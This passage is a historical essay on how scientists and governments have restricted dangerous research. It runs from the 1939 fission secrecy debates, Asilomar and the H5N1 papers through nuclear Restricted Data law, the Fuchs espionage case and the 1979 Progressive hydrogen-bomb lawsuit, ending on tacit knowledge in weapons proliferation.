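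News of uranium fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus by a neutron, reached New York in January 1939. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, but nobody had yet made the measurements to find out. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

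On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later cable him about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found this independently. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi then reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to hold them.

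Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would submit papers to establish who had discovered what, but journals would delay publication. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but he agreed to cooperate. Joliot replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Soon afterwards he said he would publish.

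The French had several reasons for publishing. An American news service had wrongly reported that a team in Washington had already announced their result, so it no longer seemed to be secret. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. Weart points out that they were right about the kind of bomb physicists then imagined, which would have contained tons of natural uranium.

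In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic scientist releases the result. Joliot fits this description only loosely, because his decision depended at least as much on what he expected his competitors to do as on how much harm he foresaw. An authority over all the laboratories could have removed his worry about competitors, but none covered both Paris and New York.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and in Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research programmes in both countries. A pact not to publish would probably have delayed them by months at most, since the release of neutrons was already public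 and two groups had discovered it within weeks of each other.

### How the American journals came to agree

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors in February 1940 and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The US government declined to act. At a meeting that April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

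They did so after a mistake. In May, at Szilard's urging, Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. According to Weart, they had not seen what their work had to do with fission. Neither man was careless or opposed to secrecy, but their result looked harmless to anyone who had not read Turner's withheld paper.

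Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had been pressing for censorship at the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors to propose that they send sensitive papers to a committee before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, called this voluntary arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", but adds that war work soon absorbed most physicists and left the committee with almost nothing to review.

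Much of Breit's plan resembled Szilard's of the year before. Szilard's group had already enlisted John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers, and both plans let authors keep their claim to priority. But the war had changed physicists' minds. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how Tate prepared 18 withheld papers and letters for print in 1946. Two of them, from early 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium. Despite the five-year delay, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan still received credit for the discovery and shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

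Tate asked Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the bomb project's declassification committee, whether to go ahead. Tolman replied that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anybody, though a prudent man would. That freedom ended within months, when Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data. Fermi later remarked that physicists, not generals, had started nuclear secrecy, and that Szilard was mostly responsible (quoted in Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

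### Whether silence about graphite misled Germany

The best-known claim for this self-censorship concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi "really lost his temper", but their senior colleague George Pegram eventually asked him to keep it secret. German physicists measured carbon themselves, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggested that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist made a similar argument in a 2002 history of classification for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

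The argument holds only if the Germans made an error that the American figure would have corrected. Werner Heisenberg encouraged the belief that they had by blaming his colleague Walther Bothe after the war for the German measurement, which Bothe had made in January 1941. The historian Mark Walker has long criticised writers for accepting Heisenberg's account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) re-examines the wartime reports and argues that Bothe was right in practice, because the best graphite German industry could supply was too impure to use.

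According to Park and colleagues, the Germans knew about the impurities. Wilhelm Hanle found them within a few months of Bothe's experiment, and army reviewers acknowledged them in February 1942 but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had ended in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. The Americans also had only narrow margins until they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania. They then obtained the highest wartime priority for making graphite from it. Park and colleagues also think Fermi's encouraging figure of 1940 was too low because of experimental error.

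This account of the German decision seems stronger to me because it is based on documents written at the time rather than on Heisenberg's recollections.

 

Bothe could have learned sooner from an American publication that impurities were the problem. That might have saved some months, but Germany would still have needed the coke, and access to it probably mattered more than the secrecy. Weart's claim also covers British and Soviet physicists, who neglected carbon too, and the German evidence does not settle whether the missing figure held them back.

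### What Soviet physicists learned from the silence

Withholding papers can give information away. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, correctly inferred a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, the physicist Rudolf Peierls thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the halt in publication more weight, reporting that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists took it as confirmation of the danger and lobbied Moscow harder.

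Spies had already supplied better evidence. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway explains that a British report judging a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nothing happened at first, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Flerov's letter was one influence among several. Still, secrecy apparently made outsiders search harder in this case, contrary to an assumption of the simple model of how long a secret lasts.

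Holloway also describes a paper that Peierls, then a refugee in Britain, published in 1940 after wondering whether he should. It gave a method for calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction needs. The method became the basis of the memorandum with which he and Otto Frisch persuaded Britain that a bomb was feasible. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same paper for their own calculation. Peierls had suspected a danger, but the paper's importance became clear only when he and others applied it.

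### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut, and some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread new genes. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

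Szilard had wanted physicists to continue their experiments and hide the results, whereas Paul Berg's group asked biologists to stop the experiments and explained why in public. Nobody had to guess what the silence meant, as Flerov had with the physicists. The 11 signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed, and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Others had already raised that concern. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would slow cancer research and that scientists ought to accept some risk.

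The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the pause was "universally observed". This can be true only of open science, because the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme in those years, and a letter in a journal could not restrain it.

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Trust in Science* describes how they partly lifted the ban and replaced it with graded precautions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. This made judging experiments easier, because participants only had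 to decide how carefully to do an experiment rather than whether it was safe, and they could revise their decision later.

The participants had no power to enforce their recommendations. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned them into guidelines for institutions that took its money. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that private companies complied voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further. A new review board had to agree on rules acceptable to the city council, or the research would face a complete ban. The board held public meetings twice a week throughout autumn 1976, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance covering recombinant DNA work within the city. Residents had asked for a biohazards committee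 and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. Even with these rules, Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the fears expressed at Asilomar were greatly overstated, and the NIH relaxed many of its rules as evidence accumulated. The false alarm did fairly little harm, since the original pause lasted seven months and biologists went on to make human insulin and vaccines with recombinant DNA. But they learned that most of the work was safe largely by doing it under precautions, which is an option only when a mistake would be survivable.

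### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

By late 2011 doctors had confirmed fewer than 600 human infections with H5N1 bird flu, but more than half of those patients had died. The virus rarely passed between people. That year Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with NIH funding, each produced a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study human flu. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

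The US government referred both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but remove details that would let others repeat the work. The editors were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to share the full papers with researchers who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year.

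In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, which made it look less dangerous than press reports had suggested. Officials had also found no workable way to share the details with selected researchers only, partly because of export and freedom-of-information laws. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

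*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier's followed in June, after a dispute with the Dutch government. European Union rules required a licence to export technology connected with certain pathogens, and the government held that sending the paper to an American journal counted as export. Fouchier argued that the exemption for basic scientific research covered him, and at first said he would publish without permission. He then applied under protest and received a licence in late April.

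Erasmus went to court on principle to challenge the export licence requirement, which had briefly acted as a prior restraint on a scientific paper. In 2013 a district court in Haarlem upheld the requirement and ruled that the exemptions for basic research and for information already in the public domain did not apply. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside because Erasmus had received its licence and so had nothing left to litigate. The courts never settled whether a European scientist needs the state's permission to publish such work.

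The board reversed its advice on essentially the same experiments in little over three months, partly and reasonably because it had new information. But a third of those voting still thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous, so even a specialist panel with the full manuscripts could not agree on whether the danger justified secrecy. The board also met very late, after Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and colleagues and reviewers had seen the papers. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people could have misused them.

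### Funding pauses and current American policy

After the flu dispute, the US government shifted its attention from publication to the experiments themselves. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten, which suggests that the first definition was too broad.

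The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposed experiments on potential pandemic pathogens before funding them. Reviewers considered only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics disagreed about whether the risky work was rare or the NIH was failing to refer it. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, effective 6 May 2025, that made researchers and their institutions responsible for spotting such experiments.

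On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and ended federal support for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that break the new rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Officials had 120 days to write the replacement policy, but missed the September 2025 deadline.

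In the meantime, funders and scientists had to decide what counted as dangerous. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including work on tuberculosis. A broad definition covers more of the dangerous experiments but also more of the research that might protect people from disease. As with Asilomar, federal funding rules do not bind privately funded laboratories. The order called for a strategy to cover privately funded research, including proposals for legislation if existing powers were inadequate. Licensing laboratories directly would cover them regardless of who funded them.

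### A withheld toxin and a warning about mirror life

In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, from an infant with botulism. They believed existing antitoxins would not work well against it, so they withheld the toxin's gene sequence, which researchers would normally deposit in a public database. They planned to release it once a treatment existed. This is perhaps the clearest of these cases of a narrow restriction with a condition for ending it.

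Tests by other scientists, including some at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, then showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Researchers published the sequence within about a year of the first report. The discoverers had reason to be careful, and withholding the sequence for so short a time probably did little harm. But independent testing corrected their estimate of the danger, and withholding data makes such corrections harder. If they had also kept the bacterium from other laboratories, the mistaken belief that no treatment worked could have lasted much longer.

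The warning about mirror life came at a much earlier stage of research. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same forms of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without the predators that normally keep bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create one, and that funders not support attempts to, unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

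Nobody could yet build a mirror organism, and the scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away. This gave them an advantage over Szilard and the flu board, because no finished result was waiting for publication and few laboratories had much to lose by stopping. They also published a long technical report on the risks so that other scientists could check their reasoning, accepting that it would draw attention to the idea. They did not ask for a halt to work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs.

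The evidence on mirror bacteria is necessarily indirect, because nobody can test how one would behave in a human body without first making it. The cautious approach used after Asilomar was to do experiments under containment and relax the rules later, but here that would require the very step that those calling for restraint want to prevent. Other scientists have questioned how well such an organism could feed and grow in a world of ordinary molecules. If their doubts are justified, science will lose little by restraint as long as it applies only to whole cells. But if the danger is real, every laboratory capable of making a mirror bacterium has to refrain, including those whose scientists never agreed to do so.

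## Nuclear secrecy by law

Unlike a pact among scientists, a law can bind people who never agreed to secrecy. The United States passed such a law for nuclear energy, the Atomic Energy Act, in 1946. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, that act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. Most other government secrets rest on presidential orders.

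Legal restriction should work for nuclear secrets if it works anywhere, because the penalties were severe and few people could use the knowledge. Soviet espionage is a test of whether insiders kept the secret, and a 1979 magazine article is a test of whether officials could tell what was secret.

### Compartments and the Smyth Report

The system began in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its managers divided the work into compartments and told people only what their own task required, a rule called need to know. Quist traces the practice to the civilian scientists who had organised weapons research before the army took over, though many of the project's scientists complained about it and blamed the army. The civilian organisers wanted to convince officers that academics could keep a secret. The secretary of their committee later thought such rigid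 division had been unnecessary.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, enforced the rule strictly. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. Quist reports that compartments significantly delayed the wartime work at least once, and that they allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because people there had not been told about the danger.

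After Hiroshima the US government could no longer hide the Manhattan Project's existence, so it tried to control what people learned about it. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing, it released the Smyth Report, written by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves, Smyth and Tolman had agreed in advance that the report could include a fact if readers needed it to understand the project, if it was already generally known or deducible, or if it had no significance for making bombs.

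The Smyth Report set the limits of what former project staff could discuss. In its foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act. The report is mostly about physics because much of the physics was already public, while the chemistry and engineering were not. Foreign readers could still learn from it which general approaches the Americans had tried and that several had worked.

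### Restricted Data

Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, of December 1945, would have let basic science circulate freely and restricted only "related technical information". The senators who revised it could not find a workable boundary between the two. In early 1946 they also learned of Soviet spying on nuclear work in Canada and the United States. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told them that espionage law did not stop private individuals from passing on military information they had discovered themselves. In April the senators changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and created a single new category, Restricted Data.

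They expected secrecy to protect the country only temporarily, and less each day. In their report, which the House Committee on Government Operations quotes, they wrote that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over".

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

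Officials read this wording as making information born secret for two reasons. "All data" is not limited by author, so it seems to cover a hobbyist's calculations as well as a government laboratory's. And anything that fits the definition stays secret until somebody releases it. An official must decide that disclosure would damage national security before making something an ordinary government secret, but with Restricted Data, officials can only recognise that a fact fits the definition, or declassify it. The Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information says the American classification system split in 1946 for this reason, with Congress governing nuclear secrets and the president governing the rest.

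It is less clear that Congress meant the law to cover private citizens. In 1947 the attorney general saw "considerable indication" that it did, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove any doubt. Congress never added them. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, wrote a study of the doctrine for the House Committee on Government Operations. He found that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the army, relied on the doctrine for decades but almost never named it. In the 1950s the Commission avoided the difficult case by keeping all research that involved Restricted Data under its own contracts and access agreements.

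That case arose in 1960, when American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a uranium-enriching machine that might one day work in small, easily hidden plants. The Commission responded in 1961 by extending its security rules to such companies, even if they never asked to see a government secret. Later in the decade, Quist reports, it asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research, and they did. Regulations issued in 1998 required the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to decide personally whether to classify private information. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a way of enriching uranium with lasers.

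Congress had rewritten the Act in 1954, mainly because industry wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share civil nuclear technology with friendly countries. The definition hardly changed, but declassification became easier. Under the 1946 Act the Commission could release only what it could publish without "adversely affecting" national defence, which could rule out almost any useful fact. The new test was "undue risk", which lets officials weigh a small danger against a benefit. The 1954 Act also allowed them to move information about the military use of weapons into a category that became known as Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this information is still secret, but soldiers can read it with ordinary military clearances.

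In practice the system works roughly as follows:

1. Officials at the Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's powers in 1977, determine whether a piece of information fits the definition.
2. Small committees of specialists write classification guides, which list the facts that are secret. Reviewers apply the guides to documents and mark each one Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.
3. Readers need both a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know the contents for government-approved work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Part 1045* includes both in its definition of an authorised holder. A Q clearance covers every level, while the L clearance that followed the 1954 Act was for Confidential material.
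4. The information stays secret until a senior official declassifies it. Most other government secrets now have a date on which they lapse unless someone extends them, but Restricted Data has none.

Declassification was slow from the start. The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, and reviewers had to check nearly every one. By August 1948 it had declassified work on mathematics and instruments and much of the work in physics and biology, but effectively none on uranium or plutonium. In 1979 officials reviewed 25 Manhattan Project patent applications that had been kept in sealed packages for nearly 35 years, and found that all of them still contained Restricted Data.

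### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He came to America with a British team in late 1943, worked on uranium enrichment in New York, and moved in August 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1945 he gave his courier a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, some of it before the first test. He later passed on early American hydrogen bomb ideas, which turned out not to work. He confessed in January 1950.

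Clearance failed because British officials approved Fuchs despite reports of his communist past, and the Americans relied on that approval. The failure of compartments is harder to remedy. Dividing up a secret protects it from most of the staff, but a few people must still combine the pieces. Fuchs was one of them because he was a theorist, and theorists at Los Alamos had to know how the parts of the bomb fitted together. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had also insisted that scientists there discuss their problems freely so that they would solve them faster.

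Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos. If the laboratory averaged 2,000 staff over two and a half years, that is four spies in 5,000 person-years, or 0.0008 per person per year, about three times the highest leak rate that Grimes derived from exposed conspiracies. At that rate, a laboratory of 2,000 could expect to keep a secret from Moscow for less than eight months. The staff figure is approximate, and the four spies differed greatly in what they knew. Even so, a foreign intelligence service that recruits insiders can evidently produce far more leaks than public scandals would suggest.

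Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data to coordinate their research, check their results and set a goal, rather than simply building a bomb from his papers, the historian Alex Wellerstein explained in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Few of them knew that the intelligence existed. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, read it and guided colleagues who had to redo the experiments and calculations, partly because Beria still feared a deception. Such a check still saves time, because a team that gets the expected answer can move on. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, which Soviet leaders preferred because they knew it worked. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own.

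In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that the spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. Holloway's later estimate, made with access to Soviet sources, is similar, at one to two years. Containment failed badly, but if both estimates are right, perfect loyalty in the Manhattan Project would have extended the American monopoly only from 1949 to about 1951.

The 1946 Act required background investigations, which might have caught someone like Fuchs. Fear of spies had led Congress to restrict even people who had never had access to a secret, but this "born secret" doctrine would have made no difference to Fuchs, because he was an approved insider and was already committing a crime.

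### The hydrogen bomb article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and held no security clearance. He decided to determine how a hydrogen bomb works.

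He spent six months reading published sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, with the Energy Department's permission and usually after telling them what he was doing. When a congressman submitted questions about plutonium production on his behalf, the department classified the questions. Some of the people he met may have accidentally revealed classified details, so the article does not prove that anyone could have found everything in a library.

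In February 1979 the magazine sent the department a draft and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, federal judge Warren (1979) temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. He accepted that some of the information was public, but found that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. He added that Morland had needed skill to select and combine the public facts, which is the mosaic theory applied to a journalist.

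Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a manual. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote; the work takes a large industry and many able scientists. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print in 1971. Those papers were historical, and no specific statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered them.

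Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing it to publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This comparison largely neglects probability. Suppose that publication raises the chance of a nuclear war by q, that such a war would do harm H, and that silencing the magazine would do harm C. An injunction is justified if qH is greater than C. Warren mainly compared H with C, and since H is enormous, almost any value of q would justify an injunction. The same reasoning could justify suppressing any article with a remote bearing on nuclear weapons. And if somebody else is about to print the same information, q is close to zero, however destructive the weapon is.

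Warren had some evidence about q. The secretaries of state and defence told him that publication would make the spread of hydrogen bombs more likely. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the American bomb, swore that the article's main concepts were not in the public literature. But Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Ray Kidder, who designed weapons at the Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's case. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but expected it to produce only more conflicting opinions.

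People who had worked on nuclear weapons or in government laboratories disagreed about whether the information was still secret. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. In June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the information in the public domain, and kept the injunction in place.

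### How a censor confirms a guess

To win in court, the government had to argue that Morland's article was accurate. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, stated in a public affidavit that the article was generally correct about the bomb's basic principles. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, swore that it went far beyond any other publication in identifying the design that American weapons used. The House Committee on Government Operations pointed out that the Energy Department's own rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny such articles.

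Warren made the problem worse in his published findings. He wrote that public information suggested several possible designs but that nobody had correctly described the American one. Several drafts of the article had circulated, and anyone who obtained one would now know which design to believe.

A censor's objection can itself reveal information. Suppose a foreign team has ten candidate designs and considers them equally likely. If American censors always object to the correct design, and also to one in five of the wrong ones, an objection raises the probability of that design from 10% to about 36%. A sworn statement that the design is correct raises it almost to certainty. Censors could avoid giving hints by objecting to every design, but they would then suppress a lot of harmless error. They could also avoid hints by never commenting, but they would then let the correct design through.

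Four scientists at Argonne complained about the affidavits in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The department classified the letter, and the student newspaper at Berkeley printed it anyway. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator and set out a design of his own. He had not seen Morland's article, and his version was less accurate. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order against the Berkeley newspaper, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September 1979.

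The government then dropped its case. According to *The H Bomb Case*, the restraint on the magazine had lasted six months and 19 days. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. A month later he published corrections, some of them based on information he had gathered during the lawsuit.

### Why the constitutional question stayed open

A preliminary injunction only keeps things as they are until a full trial, and there was no trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is only a dismissal, dated 1 October. The Supreme Court never considered the case. Warren had held that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad, but he did not expressly rule on whether information can be born secret. In September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone, so no criminal court examined the doctrine either.

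Commentators disagree about the ruling's value as a precedent. The House Committee on Government Operations thought it unclear, since no higher court had reviewed the ruling. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, treats the ruling as a continuing precedent for judges who must make decisions about classified information.

The Energy Department told the committee that the Act had worked well in court. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the Act had not suppressed the information. He asked whether the threat of using the law was more effective than the law itself, and the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, conceded that this "may very well be true". Uncertainty about the law made the threat more useful, because a small publisher might prefer to remove a paragraph than risk a defence like that of *The Progressive*, which had spent about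 $250,000. In 1950, when the Commission objected to an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, *Scientific American* deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies.

### Who decides, and what they know

Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about three people probably wrote and checked the Restricted Data clause, and that about seven set the guidelines for the whole classification system. He found that they were reasonable people who disagreed with one another and could not predict the future. Their choices have lasted for decades, and he thinks later officials should feel free to reconsider them.

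Wellerstein also thinks officials are bad at judging what outsiders already know. They rarely have experience searching public sources, so they may keep secret something anyone can read on Wikipedia. They are also inconsistent with each other. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide, from which different reviewers had deleted slightly different passages. By comparing the copies, he could sometimes restore the full text, which was usually dull.

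The House Committee on Government Operations retells the journalist Ben Bagdikian's account of an episode in the Pentagon Papers case. To show a judge the worst damage that publication could do, the director of the National Security Agency sent him a decoded North Vietnamese naval order, in sealed envelopes inside a briefcase chained to a courier. The government argued that publishing the order would reveal that the Americans could read enemy messages. A *Washington Post* reporter thought he recognised the text, and found it in a volume of Senate hearings that the government had printed in 1968.

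Officials with such a poor view of the outside world will often misidentify secrets. The best defence of their caution is that they can later release a fact they wrongly withheld, but cannot take back one they wrongly published. Wellerstein paraphrases Lewis Strauss, a chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, as saying that a secret once released is released forever. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which generally opposed secrecy, accepted this reasoning in the 1950s and held back information about the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein grants that the logic is sound for most individual facts, since publishing one technical detail rarely does much good and might conceivably help a hostile state.

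The argument for waiting is weaker as a rule for the whole system. It nearly always justifies keeping any single fact secret, and since Restricted Data has no expiry date, officials can wait indefinitely. The result is what Wellerstein calls an "incredibly swollen collection of secrets", most of them probably unimportant. Waiting also preserves the choice of whether to publish only while nobody else can, and in 1979 Hansen and a local newspaper published without official consent.

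Wellerstein does not expect outsiders to be able to check secrecy decisions, because a convincing explanation of why a fact is secret would often reveal it. He sees more promise in meetings like those the government held in the 1990s between classification officials and university scientists, historians and people who lived near weapons plants. He thinks such meetings would not change the system quickly, but they might show reviewers that they could safely release slightly more.

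## Written knowledge, working skill and the spread of weapons

The case of *The Progressive* left open how much a written secret helps a country that has no bomb industry. This question bears on necessity, the premise that outsiders cannot do the harm without the knowledge. Keeping a document secret stops a would-be bomb-maker only if the document is what he lacks. Nuclear weapons are a good test of the premise, because much of the knowledge has been public for decades, yet only nine states have the bomb.

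### Recipes and skill

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Knowledge is explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, and so store it, copy it and send it to strangers. It is tacit if nobody has put it into that form, and perhaps nobody could.

Readers of Antonio Neri's 1612 manual on glassmaking could learn what to melt, but they needed long practice at a furnace to judge by eye when the glass was ready to blow and to turn the pipe at the right speed to keep the glass from sagging. This may be why Colbert wanted Venetian workers and not just their recipes.

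Scientists depend on such skill too. In the 1930s physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but people elsewhere often could not build one without help from someone trained at Berkeley. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist who brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

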